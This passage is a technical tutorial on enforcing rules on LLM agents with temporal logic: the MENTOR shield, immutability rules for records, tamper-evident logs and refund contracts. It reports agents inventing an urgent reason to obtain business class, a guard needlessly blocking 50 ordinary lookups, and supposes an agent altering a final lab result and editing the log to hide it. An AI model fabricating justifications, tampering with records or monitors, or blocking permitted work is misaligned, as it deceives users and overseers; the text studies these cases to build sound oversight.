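P3 is about an argument of the booking call. A drafter could reject bad calls by defining a proposition that is true whenever the agent books business class without permission, and forbidding it with G and ¬. But this formula can only accept or reject a call whose arguments are already filled in. It doesn't specify which arguments would be acceptable, and a blocked agent needs that information. Arguments can also be numbers or free text, and a formula can't have a separate proposition for each possible value.

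MENTOR therefore gives argument limits to Z3, the constraint solver that Agent-C also uses. For a flight from x to y, the condition is

origin = x ∧ destination = y ∧ (class ≠ business ∨ B),

where B is true if the trace establishes both an urgent reason and the lack of an economy seat. MENTOR calculates B from the trace and lets the solver look for values of the arguments. If B is false, the solver can replace "business" with "economy" and leave the route unchanged. The condition excludes nothing but business class, so a tool that also sold first-class tickets would need another constraint.

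In the paper's example, the user asks for a business-class flight from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The run has five steps:

1. The agent tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call under P1 and suggests the distance check.
2. The agent tries to book a flight, which MENTOR blocks for the same reason.
3. The agent checks the distance. The result is 700 km, so the ban in P2 doesn't start.
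4. The agent tries to book a flight in business class. The order of the calls is now correct, but MENTOR blocks the call under P3 and suggests economy.
5. The agent books an economy seat, the airline confirms it, and the agent may end the run.

In SOP-Bench, a benchmark of industrial procedures, the researchers found real cases where an agent called tools in the correct order but with wrong arguments. In one group of tasks, the agent looks up a patient's insurance status and other details, then has to pass the results to a registration tool. The benchmark's version of that tool ignores its inputs and returns the stored correct answer, and the scorer doesn't check them either. Of the runs by an unshielded Qwen3 model that SOP-Bench counted as successful, 68% contained a registration whose inputs did not match the lookups, compared with none when the model ran with MENTOR.

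### Two rules that leave no way out

So far, each violation has involved one rule. Rules can also be harmless separately and impossible to satisfy together. Take these two:

- Every refund is eventually followed by a receipt: G(refund → F receipt).
- No receipt may be sent after the account is closed: G(close → G ¬receipt).

Suppose the agent closes the account and then makes a refund. The trace *close*, *refund* is not a bad prefix for either rule alone, because a continuation with a receipt can satisfy the receipt rule and one without a receipt can satisfy the closure rule. But a continuation with a receipt violates the closure rule, and one without a receipt violates the receipt rule, so the trace is a bad prefix for the two rules together.

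If each rule had its own monitor, both monitors would allow the refund. The closure monitor would then block the receipt, the receipt monitor would prevent the run from ending without it, and the agent would be stuck. The last chance to prevent this is before the refund. Together, the two rules imply an unwritten third rule, G(close → G ¬refund). They also imply that the agent may not close the account while a receipt is still due.

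Agent-C would also reject the refund, because its solver looks for one continuation that satisfies all the rules and would find none. MENTOR does more of the computation in advance by compiling the rules into a game.

### How the game marks each call

The game is a graph on which the agent and its environment take turns. The agent chooses a call, and the environment chooses the result. Each vertex stands for what the rest of the run has to satisfy. The table shows the full game for the refund example. The two original rules apply throughout, and the second column shows what the calls so far have added.

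| Calls so far | Added requirement | refund | receipt | close | end the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| refund | F receipt | allowed | progressing | unsafe | unsafe |
| refund, receipt | none | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| close | G ¬receipt | unsafe | unsafe | allowed | allowed |
| close, refund | F receipt ∧ G ¬receipt | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

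The requirement in the last row is a contradiction, so no call can make the run comply. The refund in the row above is therefore unsafe, although it breaks no rule itself.

These marks form a "strategy template". An unsafe call violates a requirement immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. A progressing call brings the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty. The agent may choose any call that isn't unsafe, so the template limits its options without fixing a plan.

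The refund example also shows why separate templates for separate rules are not enough. After *close* and *refund*, a template for the receipt rule would mark the receipt as progressing, while one for the closure rule would mark it as unsafe. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, prove that templates for several goals can simply be combined if they have no such conflict. If they do, the algorithm has to find a new template for the goals together, and that template may exclude vertices from which each goal was achievable by itself.

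This kind of reasoning can take a great deal of computing time. In *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) show that several related problems are 2EXPTIME-complete, including identifying from the trace the move by which an agent violates its specification. The computing time for these problems can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the specification. MENTOR avoids such heavy computation during a run by building the game once per manual and then only following the calls and results through it.

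The environment's turns matter because the agent doesn't control what its tools return. Agent-C had to exclude some rules because its solver could assume that a future lookup would succeed, whereas in a game the environment decides whether it does. But if the environment were a true opponent, it could make every booking fail, and no agent could guarantee a trip. Anand and colleagues use a weaker test for MENTOR, in which a call is safe if some compliant complete trace still exists after it. The template therefore keeps a successful booking possible but doesn't guarantee it.

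### From marks to advice

MENTOR can communicate with the agent through a prompt shield, which adds text to the tool's output. If the shield blocks a call, the text quotes the rule from the manual and suggests a call that would be allowed. If the call is safe but a duty is still open, the call runs and the text reminds the agent of the duty and suggests a call that would make progress toward fulfilling it. The shield also prevents the run from ending while a duty is open, but only up to a preset number of calls, which was 25 in most of the experiments. After that, the agent can stop without fulfilling the duty.

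The token shield also changes next-token probabilities as the model writes a call. It sets the probability of tokens that can lead only to unsafe tools to zero, adds ηb to the probability of tokens that lead to a progressing call, and then rescales all probabilities to add up to 1. In the experiments, η was 0.5. The counter b starts at 1 and rises by 1 after each step without the progressing call. For example, if the one token that leads to the progressing call has a probability of 10% and the shield masks nothing, the boost raises it to 40% at the first step, 55% at the second and 64% at the third.

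Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) developed the technique in *Follow the STARs* for policies learned by trial and error, such as those that steer robots. They prove that a run under their shield satisfies the specification if it starts in a state from which this is possible. The token shield has no such guarantee. It restricts each argument separately, so the model can still write a forbidden combination of arguments, and MENTOR has to check the finished call again.

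### What the experiments found

The MENTOR evaluation used eight domains from three benchmarks. Four came from MANTRA, two from AgentOrca, which covers banking and healthcare, and two from SOP-Bench. The main results exclude the SOP-Bench domains because of the scoring flaw.

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) takes its domains from a company's operations manual, a fan-made guide to the doctor's job in the video game *Sneaky Sasquatch*, and retail and airline policies adapted from τ²-bench. It scores each run with fixed checks on the run's trace, without a language model as judge. One type of check forbids a call after some other call, so the benchmark itself contains absence-after rules. The same four researchers wrote both papers, so the results on AgentOrca, a benchmark by another group, are a useful cross-check.

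The table shows the share of successful runs on MANTRA, averaged over four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen3 (8 billion), Qwen3.6 (27 billion) and the small Gemma 4. Progent is a guard in which a language model writes rules during the run and a program enforces them.

| Domain | No guard | AgentSpec | Progent | DynaGuard | MENTOR, prompt | MENTOR, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
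| Operations | 56% | 65% | 58% | 36% | 76% | 69% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 51% | 48% | 48% | 48% | 72% | 70% |
| Retail | 31% | 39% | 34% | 26% | 48% | 49% |
| Airline | 45% | 51% | 46% | 36% | 65% | 63% |

Both versions of MENTOR have higher averages than every other guard in all four domains. But Qwen3.6, the strongest of the four models, did better with AgentSpec than with the prompt shield on operations (84% against 79%) and slightly better on retail (51% against 49%).

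For AgentOrca, the paper reports the share of tasks in which all five runs succeeded, which is a stricter measure. With the prompt shield, this share rose from 0% to 76% for Llama 3.1 in the banking domain and from 15% to 82% for Gemma 4 in healthcare. Qwen3.6 had less room to improve and rose from 82% to 90% and from 87% to 92%. The researchers did not test the other guards on AgentOrca.

They also tested two smaller commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on MANTRA. The prompt shield made both more consistent, but it also prevented some successful runs. On Sneaky Sasquatch, the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini solved in all five runs rose from 49% to 63%, while the share it solved at least once fell from 95% to 86%. This may be because an error in the formal rules can block a correct call every time, whereas an unshielded agent sometimes succeeds by luck.

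The exact size of the gains is uncertain. In the main results, unshielded Qwen3 solves 45% of the operations tasks in all five runs, but a later comparison of labellers gives 28% for the same measure.

Much of the difference between the guards comes from what happens after they block a call. In one flight-booking task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls by Gemma 4 in a row, including simple lookups, because it wrongly required the user to confirm each one. In another task, the user wanted business class on a short flight without an urgent need. AgentSpec blocked this request in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy, and in 5 runs the agent booked nothing. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent need after the booking tool returned a message that one was required. Progent's rules checked only that the class was valid, so they didn't block the invented reason. Agent-C, which informs the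 model of rejected calls, would have been an interesting comparison, but its code was not available.

The prompt shield's advice helps only if the model follows it. In a Sneaky Sasquatch task, Llama 3.1 tried to give a patient milk without first checking the food inventory. The prompt shield blocked the call and named the missing check, but the model tried other calls, repeated the blocked one and never treated the patient. With the token shield, the model checked the inventory, found cheese and gave it to the patient.

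The shields cost little money to run, but they can make tasks take longer. The researchers translated each manual into formal rules once, using Claude Opus 5 on a $100-a-month subscription. They describe the added delay per call as negligible, which holds for Qwen3 on operations, where a call took about 10 seconds with or without either shield. But shielded agents made more calls. Multiplying the average time per call by the average number of calls gives about 43 seconds per task without a shield, 51 with the prompt shield and 87 with the token shield.

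### When the labeller errs

The user's request is ordinary text, and a distance check may also return a sentence instead of a number. MENTOR uses a second language model, the labeller, to turn this text into data for the formulas. The labeller reads the request once and records the route, the class and whether the user gave an urgent reason. For each text result, it picks one label, such as "at least 500 km", from a short list, or none. Every later step is deterministic, so none of them corrects a wrong label.

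For P2, the consequences depend on the error:

- If the labeller records 350 km as "at least 500 km", the ban never starts, and the agent can book the flight. The formula is true of the recorded trace.
- If it records 700 km as a short distance, the ban starts and stays. A second check with the correct label doesn't lift it, because the inner G lasts until the end of the trace.
- If it picks no label, *distance_small* is false and the ban doesn't start. The call itself still satisfies P1, so the flight goes through.

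Misreading the request can be just as harmful. If the labeller records the wrong destination, MENTOR will require a booking the user never asked for.

The choice of labeller strongly affected the results on Sneaky Sasquatch. With Qwen3 as the agent, 80% of tasks succeeded in all three runs when GPT-4.1 was the labeller, and 70% did with the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini. With five open-weight models not specially trained for labelling, the share was between 2% and 7%. Without any shield, the same agent solved at least 33% of these tasks in all five runs, so a shield with a poor labeller was much worse than no shield. On retail, the choice of labeller made little difference, with all scores between 35% and 44%.

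A small model can be a good labeller. Anand and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on labels from GPT-4.1, and it reached 68% on Sneaky Sasquatch without any training examples from that domain. GPT-4.1 cost between 0.3 and 1.24 US cents per task.

A drafter can also choose a formula that handles a missing label better. If *distance_large* is true only where the labeller has recorded at least 500 km, the precedence rule ¬booked_flight W distance_large blocks flights until that label appears. If a result is unlabelled, the agent cannot book the flight but can repeat the check. The absence-after rule allows the flight in that case because it treats a missing label as a long distance.

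## Immutability: a recorded result that may not change

The flight ban in Anand and colleagues' travel manual restricts the calls an agent may make. Other policies protect existing data. Suppose an agent manages a laboratory's water tests. For each sample, it enters a result (pass, fail or unclear), which it may revise while the record is a draft. Once the agent marks the record as final, the result must stay the same for the rest of the trace. Without this rule, an agent under pressure to get a well approved could change a final result from fail to pass.

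The propositions for this rule describe a stored record instead of a call. Whether *final* and *result = fail* are true depends on the state of the laboratory's database right after each call, even if the call only looked up a phone number. The program that builds the trace therefore has to read the record after every call or work out its contents from earlier writes.

### A bit that can switch on but not off

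The simplest immutability rule is G(p → G p), which means once p is true, it stays true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it accepts 0 0 1 1 and 0 0 0 0 but rejects 0 1 0. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten values, it accepts 11, because p can first become true at any of the ten positions or never do so. The rule is an absence-after rule in which the forbidden event is ¬p.

The formula G(p → WX p) accepts the same traces, although it relates each position only to the next one. If p is true at position 5, it must be true at position 6, and therefore at position 7, and so on to the end of the trace.

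*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) applies this form to the sub-tasks into which an AI assistant divides a user's request. One rule makes the state ERROR permanent:

AG(state = ERROR → AX(state = ERROR)).

Another does the same for CANCELED. The letter A means "on every possible path" and comes from computation tree logic, a relative of LTL that describes all of a system's possible runs instead of a single run.

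Copying the ERROR rule into LTLf and dropping the A's gives G(error → X error), which doesn't work on finite traces. If an error occurs, the strong next operator X requires an error at every later position, including one beyond the end of the trace. The formula is therefore equivalent to G ¬error and rejects every run in which a sub-task ends in an error. Using the weak next operator WX instead avoids this.

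None of the paper's five safety rules for sub-tasks makes the COMPLETED state permanent, although other sub-tasks start once the ones they depend on are completed. Even if COMPLETED were permanent, a sub-task's output could still change, so protecting the output requires a rule about values.

### Three results and a thousand records

If p stands for *result = fail*, the one-bit rule is wrong for the laboratory in two ways. It prevents the agent from correcting a draft, and it allows a final pass to become a fail. The correct rule has one conjunct for each value v:

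G((final ∧ result = v) → G(result = v)).

If a pass becomes final, the conjunct for "pass" requires a pass at every later position, and the other two conjuncts have no effect. Deleting the record also violates the rule, because its result is then no longer "pass". Removing the final mark doesn't end the requirement, because the inner G applies until the end of the trace.

Each record needs three conjuncts, one for each value, so a policy for a laboratory with 1,000 records, each with its own propositions, needs 3,000. Making the final marks permanent with G(final → G final) adds another 1,000. A short program can generate all 4,000.

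Larger sets of values are harder. If each result is a whole number from 0 to 999,999, the same method needs a billion conjuncts for 1,000 records. But 20 bits are enough to represent such a number, and two conjuncts protect each bit:

- G((final ∧ bit) → G bit)
- G((final ∧ ¬bit) → G ¬bit)

That makes 40 conjuncts per record and 40,000 in total. Ordinary LTL can therefore protect quite large values if their size is fixed in advance, but not values of unlimited length, such as a written finding.

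### Protecting the value or forbidding a second write

A write-once rule doesn't mention values at all:

G(write → WX G ¬write).

Here *write* is true when the agent writes a result to the record. The rule needs only one formula per record and works for text of any length, but it accepts different runs. In the table, marking a record as final doesn't count as a write.

| What happens to the record | Value rule | Write-once rule |
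|---|---|---|
| The agent writes "pass" and marks it final | accepts | accepts |
| The agent writes "fail", corrects the draft to "pass" and marks it final | accepts | rejects |
| After a final "pass", the agent writes "pass" again | accepts | rejects |
| After a final "pass", the agent writes "fail" | rejects | rejects |
| After a final "pass", another program changes it to "fail" | rejects | accepts |
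| After a final "pass", another program changes it to "fail" and back between two of the agent's calls | accepts | accepts |

An agent may reasonably write the same value twice if the connection drops and it doesn't know whether the first write succeeded. The second write leaves the value unchanged but breaks the write-once rule. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that controls and records agents' actions and has the same problem with payments. The system may deliver a payment more than once, but always under the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiver recognise a repeat.

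If *write* is true for every attempt, a failed attempt uses up the agent's only permitted write. The formula G(write_ok → WX G ¬write), where *write_ok* is true only for successful writes, lets the agent retry until a write succeeds.

Only the value rule can detect a change made by another program, and only if the trace contains what the database actually holds. If the trace-building program infers the result from the agent's own writes, the trace will still show "pass" after another program has changed the result to "fail". Reading the database after every call catches that change but misses one that is reversed before the next reading.

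The two rules also differ in what a checker can prevent. It can block a second write without reading the value. To enforce the value rule on the agent's own writes, it has to compare the proposed value with the stored one before the call runs. If another program makes the change, the checker can only report it afterwards.

### Correcting a final result

Final results can be wrong, for example because someone swapped two sample bottles. The laboratory can correct a result without overwriting anything by adding a new version of the record that refers to the old one. Each version must stay unchanged, and the latest one counts as the current result. The propositions must then name a version, as in *result of version 1 = fail*, because a rule that froze the current result would reject every correction.

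Brown (2026), in *Quipu*, describes a database of this kind for facts written by AI agents. Quipu stores when a fact was recorded and when it holds in the world. Retracting a fact ends its period of validity but leaves the old entry in place. Quipu stores its own rules the same way, so an auditor can look up which rules applied when an agent wrote something. In a scripted test without a language model, Brown re-derived 50 earlier decisions after the rules changed. All 50 came out correctly under the rules in force at the time, whereas a database that kept only the latest rules would have misreported them all.

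Another way to deal with errors is to delay making a result final. *H-CRSPV* (Miao, Dai and Li, 2026) uses a challenge period for new releases of language-model weights. A release is provisional at first, and nobody can use it. A valid challenge up to and including the deadline makes it invalid. The system can finalise the release only after the deadline and only if no dispute is open, so a challenge and a finalisation are never both possible at the same moment. Once finalised, the release can't change. A replacement counts as a new release and can't shorten the challenge period of the old one.

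A dishonest or confused agent can't change a final fail, but if it is allowed to add versions, it could add one with a pass. The laboratory therefore also needs a precedence rule, for example that a supervisor must approve each correction before the agent adds it.

### Values without a limit

Suppose the result is a written finding of any length. A propositional LTL formula has finitely many propositions, and a monitor built from it has finitely many states. There are more possible texts than states, so two different texts, x and y, must leave the monitor in the same state when they become final. If the record contains x at the next position, it follows the rule if x was the final text and breaks it if y was. The monitor gives the same verdict in both cases, so one of the verdicts is wrong. To avoid this error, the monitor would have to store the text itself.

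There are several ways to write a rule that does this. One uses a quantified variable:

∀x G((final ∧ result = x) → G(result = x)).

This single formula is equivalent to the earlier rule with one conjunct for every possible value. The variable x stands for the same value at every position, so the formula can compare the final result with later ones. *Soteria* uses first-order formulas to compare data in different calls. One condition in its airline policies requires the relevant identifiers to match, and another requires the flights that the agent passes to a check to be those of the reservation it looked up. Neither condition needs a list of all possible reservations. Monitors for quantified rules in general belong in the discussion of rules about particular people and objects.

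A freeze quantifier stores a value while the formula is being evaluated. Demri and Lazić, in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*, write ↓ for storing the value at the current position in a register and ↑ for a test that the current value equals the stored one. With the result as the value at each position, the immutability rule becomes

G(final → ↓ G ↑).

For example, a record might have the results fail, pass, pass and fail at positions 1 to 4, and become final at position 2. At position 2, ↓ stores "pass". The test ↑ is then true at positions 2 and 3 but false at position 4, so the trace violates the rule.

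The same notation can express rules that involve several events. Demri and Lazić give the example G(a → ↓ X(G(a → ¬↑) ∧ F(b ∧ ↑))). If a means the agent opens a ticket, b means it closes one, and the value is the ticket number, this formula requires every opened ticket to be closed later and forbids opening the same ticket number twice.

Freeze LTL can test only whether two values are equal. Feng, Lohrey and Quaas (2014), in *Path Checking for MTL and TPTL over Data Words*, also consider timed propositional temporal logic (TPTL), which can test the difference between them. In TPTL, a rule that allows a final temperature reading to move by up to two degrees would be

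G(final → x.G(−2 ≤ x ≤ 2)).

The prefix "x." stores the current reading, and each comparison with x tests how far the reading has moved since then.

### Comparing each state with the next

The value rule can also be written without storing the final value for the rest of the run. Leslie Lamport's temporal logic of actions (TLA), which engineers use to specify distributed systems, compares each state with the next. □ is TLA's symbol for "always", and a prime marks the value after a step. The expression [A]_result means that A is true or result′ = result. The formula

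□[¬final]_result

therefore requires that at every step, the record was not final beforehand or the result stays the same. If the result is "pass" at position 4 and doesn't change in the next step, it is also "pass" at position 5, and so on.

This formula has a gap that the quantified and freeze versions don't have:

| Position | Final? | Result | Step from the previous position |
|---|---|---|---|
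| 1 | yes | fail | – |
| 2 | no | fail | allowed, because the result is unchanged |
| 3 | no | pass | allowed, because the record was not final |
| 4 | yes | pass | allowed, because the result is unchanged |

An agent can remove the final mark, change the result and mark the record as final again without violating □[¬final]_result. To prevent this, *final* must also stay true. The formula □[¬final]_⟨final, result⟩ requires any step that changes the mark or the result to start from a record that is not final. It is stricter than the quantified rule, which allows the agent to remove the final mark as long as the result never changes. The two accept the same runs only if G(final → G final) is added to the quantified rule. A laboratory that lets a supervisor reopen a record might prefer □[¬final]_result, with a separate rule about who may remove the mark.

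Ordinary LTL can express the strict version if it has a proposition *changed*, which is true wherever the result differs from the one at the previous position:

G(final → WX(final ∧ ¬changed)).

The code that evaluates *changed* must then store the previous value, so part of the rule is outside the formula. TLA has notation for comparing the old and new values. It also treats a finished run as one that repeats its last state forever, so the rule can be written in TLA without choosing between a strong and a weak "next".

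The condition in the brackets can also specify who may change something. *PerMIT* (2026), which is about long-term memory for AI agents, contains a lemma that no third party can directly alter or remove an entry in a user's local memory. In TLA notation, this would be □[owner_acts]_memory, where *owner_acts* includes actions by the owner's agent. *PerMIT* proves the lemma by going through the system's operations, without temporal logic, and showing that only those started or confirmed by the owner change local memory.

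Because of this protection, if the community of users demotes a shared entry as harmful, copies stay in local memories until their owners' agents remove them. An agent may remove entries in response to a notification, so a misleading notification could still cause it to delete a good one.

### Why checking a run is easier than checking the rules

A monitor for one record needs to store only one value, the result when the record becomes final, and compare it with the result at every later position. The formula G(final → ↓ G ↑) stores the result again wherever *final* is true, but these values are all the same unless the monitor has already found a violation. For 1,000 records, the monitor stores at most 1,000 values. If the results are long texts, it can instead store a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that in practice differs for different texts.

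Checking a recorded run is also manageable for other formulas with one register. The register can hold only values that occur in the trace, so for a trace of n calls and a formula with m parts, a checker needs to compute at most m·n² truth values. For 50 calls and ten parts, that is 25,000. But Feng and colleagues prove that checking a single run against TPTL is PSPACE-complete if formulas can store any number of values, which means that all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

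A drafter also needs to know whether any run can satisfy a set of rules, for example to find conflicts like the one between the refund receipt and the closed account. This is the satisfiability problem, and it covers every possible trace with every possible value. Demri and Lazić show that for finite traces, with one register and only future operators, an algorithm can always find the answer, but its running time can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. They also show that adding a second register or the past operator "once" makes the problem undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

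Their proof uses formulas to describe the runs of a counter machine, a simple computer that can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 and test for zero. Each subtraction shares a value with the addition it cancels. The formula must ensure that every subtraction has an earlier addition with the same value:

G(subtract → ↓ O(add ∧ ↑)).

With this condition and some others, a trace satisfies the formula exactly when it describes a correct run in which the machine reaches an accepting state. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a run exists. With one register and only future operators, the formulas can describe only faulty machines, whose counters sometimes increase by mistake. An algorithm can decide whether a faulty machine of this kind has a run that reaches an accepting state.

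The condition on subtractions has the same form as an ordinary access rule. The formula G(read → ↓ O(lookup ∧ ↑)) requires a lookup with the same value before each read, much like the rule that stopped Sophia Hernandez from opening a stranger's order. Undecidability is therefore a concern for realistic combinations of rules, although many sets are easy to check. The immutability rule alone is satisfiable, because a run in which no record becomes final satisfies it.

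Agent-C runs its solver on a similar problem before each call. These results don't apply directly because Agent-C uses a different rule language, but its two-minute time limit is a practical way to handle checks that take too long.

### Systems that prove finality by other means

The two sub-task rules for ERROR and CANCELED are written in temporal logic, but other published systems establish finality with different methods. Miao and colleagues describe the life of a model release as a labelled transition system, a list of states and the actions that lead from one to another. Their specification makes the fields of a finalised release immutable, and they argue for safety by following the permitted actions. The immutability rule is close in content to a TLA step formula, but they don't write it as one.

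*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) uses the typed lambda calculus, a mathematical model of computer programs, to prove that a log is append-only. Agents can only propose changes, and a central program, the meta-agent, decides on each proposal and is the only one that writes to the log. This also prevents errors that individual agents can't detect. For example, if two agents share a budget of $100,000 and propose to spend $45,000 and $60,000 at the same time, each amount is within the budget but the total exceeds it. The meta-agent receives both proposals and can refuse one.

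*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) deals with approvals that an agent may use only once. Each approval has a nonce, a number that identifies it, and the system adds used nonces to a record and never removes them. In LTL, this is the one-bit rule for each nonce: G(used → G used). The paper proves single use in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof assumes that the issuer is honest and that identifiers are unique, and it doesn't show that a real approval service keeps its records correctly.

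A proof of this kind covers every run in advance, but only for the design. A monitor can also catch programming errors, but only in the runs it observes. Sterling recommends using both, with an additional layer that watches for exactly the behaviour the proof rules out.

### Protecting the record that the formula reads

All versions of the immutability rule compare an old value with a newer one, so they work only if the old value remains intact. The laboratory agent, if it has command-line access, could change a final result from fail to pass. If it can also edit the log to show a pass from the start, the edited trace satisfies the rule. The change also goes undetected if the agent can overwrite the old value in the monitor's memory.

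A hash chain makes such edits detectable. In Janus, each log entry's hash depends on its content and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone could recalculate all the later hashes, but Janus also signs groups of entries with a secret key, and an auditor can check the log with the matching public key. On one machine, verifying 100 million events took 254.5 seconds.

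Many logs also record an action only after it happens. If an agent makes a payment and crashes before logging it, the log has no record of it. When Janus sits between the agent and its tools, it saves the record of the decision before it releases the payment. Arslan tested how the system behaves in crashes by killing processes 225 times.

*Right to History* (2026) uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single hash covers the whole log. An auditor can confirm that an entry is in the log without reading all the others. The paper cites earlier work in which the proof for a log of 80 million events was only 3 kilobytes. A similar proof can show that a newer snapshot of the log contains an older one unchanged, as the append-only rule requires.

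Arslan describes the limits of these methods for Janus. If an auditor receives a copy without a signed summary and has no other information about its length, someone could cut off the end without the auditor noticing. Because immutability is a safety property, if the violation is in the missing part, what remains complies with the rule. The holder of the secret key could also write a false but consistent history. Publishing the latest hash outside the system would make this harder, but Janus doesn't yet do so.

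Protecting a recorded value also preserves any error made before it entered the log. If a model reads a request for 40,000 as 4,000, Janus checks and records 4,000. In two stress tests, a simple program approved every loan application. Janus blocked all loans whose declared amount was above the limit, but still paid seven whose declared amount was lower than the amount in the application.

The most serious error that Arslan reports occurred in a log that nobody had tampered with. Janus had linked a person's approval to an attempt at a step instead of to the exact proposal. As a result, it could count an approval for 100 as an approval for 1,000,000. The missing requirement was an immutability rule for the approved amount:

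∀x G((approved ∧ amount = x) → G(amount = x)).

Janus had passed its own audit, which re-derived each decision separately. Such an audit can't detect the substitution, because the error appears only when the approved amount is compared with the amount paid. Arslan fixed the error and then had to close five ways around that fix.

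## Duties that must be met before the run ends: refund contracts

A checker can enforce a ban by refusing a call, but when an agent omits a required action, there is no call to refuse. Suppose a shop's refund agent has three rules: a supervisor must approve before any refund, no refund may exceed $42, and the customer must get a written notice afterwards. The approval rule and the cap restrict what the agent may do, while the notice is an obligation.

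Xiao and colleagues write such policies for ContrAgent as assume-guarantee contracts, a format that engineers also use to design machines controlled by software. Each contract consists of two LTLf formulas. The guarantee describes what the agent must do, and the assumption describes what its environment must provide. For the shop, the guarantee is

(¬refund W approved) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42) ∧ G(refund → F notice),

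and the assumption might be G ¬outage, where *outage* is true wherever the approval service returns an error. An assumption may contain only propositions that the environment decides, such as tool results, user messages and permissions. A guarantee may also contain those that the agent decides, such as its calls and their arguments.

A run satisfies the contract if it violates the assumption or satisfies the guarantee. A single outage therefore releases the agent from all three rules, and an unapproved refund no longer breaks the contract. ContrAgent can withhold the result that violated the assumption, but this doesn't undo anything the tool has already done. A shop that wants its rules to apply during outages should use an assumption that is always true. Xiao and colleagues do this in their own refund example, which has the same $42 cap but requires an approval in every session, even without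 a refund.

### The approval and notice rules as automata

A program can check a formula by translating it into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. The automaton makes one move for each position in the trace, depending on which propositions are true there. The trace satisfies the formula if the last move ends in a state marked as accepting.

To find the states, we split the formula into what must be true now and what must be true from the next position on. For the approval rule, this gives

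¬refund W approved = approved ∨ (¬refund ∧ WX(¬refund W approved)).

If *approved* is true, nothing remains to be satisfied, and the automaton moves to a state called "free". If there is a refund without an approval, the right-hand side is false, and the automaton moves to "broken". If there is neither an approval nor a refund, the formula is unchanged, and the automaton stays in its first state, "waiting".

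In the notice rule, F notice is equivalent to notice ∨ X F notice. If a refund occurs without a notice at the same position, both F notice and the rule itself must hold at the next position. The automaton therefore needs one state for "clear" and one for "owing".

| Rule | State | Accepting? | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬refund W approved | waiting (start) | yes | free if *approved*; broken if *refund* without *approved*; otherwise waiting |
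| | free | yes | free |
| | broken | no | broken |
| G(refund → F notice) | clear (start) | yes | owing if *refund* without *notice*; otherwise clear |
| | owing | no | clear if *notice*; otherwise owing |

The second automaton returns to "clear" after one notice, even if the agent has made five refunds. A shop that wants a notice for each refund can add G(refund → WX(¬refund W notice)), which forbids another refund until the agent has sent the notice for the previous one.

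*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that builds such an automaton for any LTLf formula. The number of states is at most exponential in the length of the formula, but the automaton may have several possible moves at one position, and removing this ambiguity can cause a second exponential increase. ContrAgent stores only the formula that remains to be satisfied and updates it after each call, so it doesn't need to build the whole automaton, and the work per call doesn't grow with the length of the run.

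### Four verdicts on an unfinished run

While a run is still going on, a monitor has to consider both the trace so far and its possible continuations. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues therefore distinguish four verdicts:

- Permanently satisfied: the trace so far satisfies the formula, and so does every continuation.
- Currently satisfied: the trace so far satisfies the formula, but some continuation violates it.
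- Currently violated: the trace so far violates the formula, but some continuation satisfies it.
- Permanently violated: the trace so far violates the formula, and so does every continuation.

A program can read the verdict from the automaton. An accepting state means "satisfied" and any other state means "violated". The verdict is permanent if no state of the opposite kind can be reached from the current one. The table shows one run through both automata.

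| The agent tries to | Approval rule | Notice rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| read the order | waiting, currently satisfied | clear, currently satisfied | the call runs |
| refund $40 | broken, permanently violated | owing, currently violated | ContrAgent blocks the call and restores the previous states |
| get approval (result: yes) | free, permanently satisfied | clear, currently satisfied | the call runs |
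| refund $40 | free, permanently satisfied | owing, currently violated | the call runs |
| end the run | free, permanently satisfied | owing, currently violated | ContrAgent asks for the notice |
| send the notice | free, permanently satisfied | clear, currently satisfied | the call runs |
| end the run | free, permanently satisfied | clear, now final | the run complies |

Blocking works for the approval rule because one identifiable call would move the automaton to "broken", but no call does that for the notice rule. The notice rule alternates between the two current verdicts until the run ends, and only then is the verdict final.

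If a run never ends, a monitor can never give a final verdict on this kind of rule. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant". The monitor can't declare this rule satisfied, because a later request might go ungranted, or violated, because a grant might still come. But if the grant must come within five time units, the monitor can detect a violation as soon as the limit has passed.

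De Giacomo and colleagues also let rules refer to the verdicts on other rules. For example, a shop could require a supervisor's review whenever the approval rule is permanently violated, perhaps because someone made a refund outside ContrAgent's control. LTLf can't in general describe which unfinished traces could still satisfy a formula, so De Giacomo and colleagues write these rules in LDLf, which extends LTLf with regular expressions.

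### Why halting a run cannot enforce the notice

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes what a monitor can enforce if it sees each step just before it happens and can only allow the step or halt the run. Because the monitor has no information about later steps and the program might stop at any point, it must reject any beginning of a run that violates the policy, even if some continuation would comply. It must also reject every violating run after a finite number of steps. Schneider showed that only safety properties meet these conditions.

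With the notice rule, the monitor has no good option at the refund. If it allows the refund, the agent may stop before sending the notice. If it halts the run, it prevents all the runs in which the agent would have sent the notice. Halting after the refund is worse, because the customer has the refund and the agent can no longer send the notice.

Schneider gives the example of a seller who has received payment. A monitor can block every action by the seller except delivering the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing.

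### Getting the notice sent anyway

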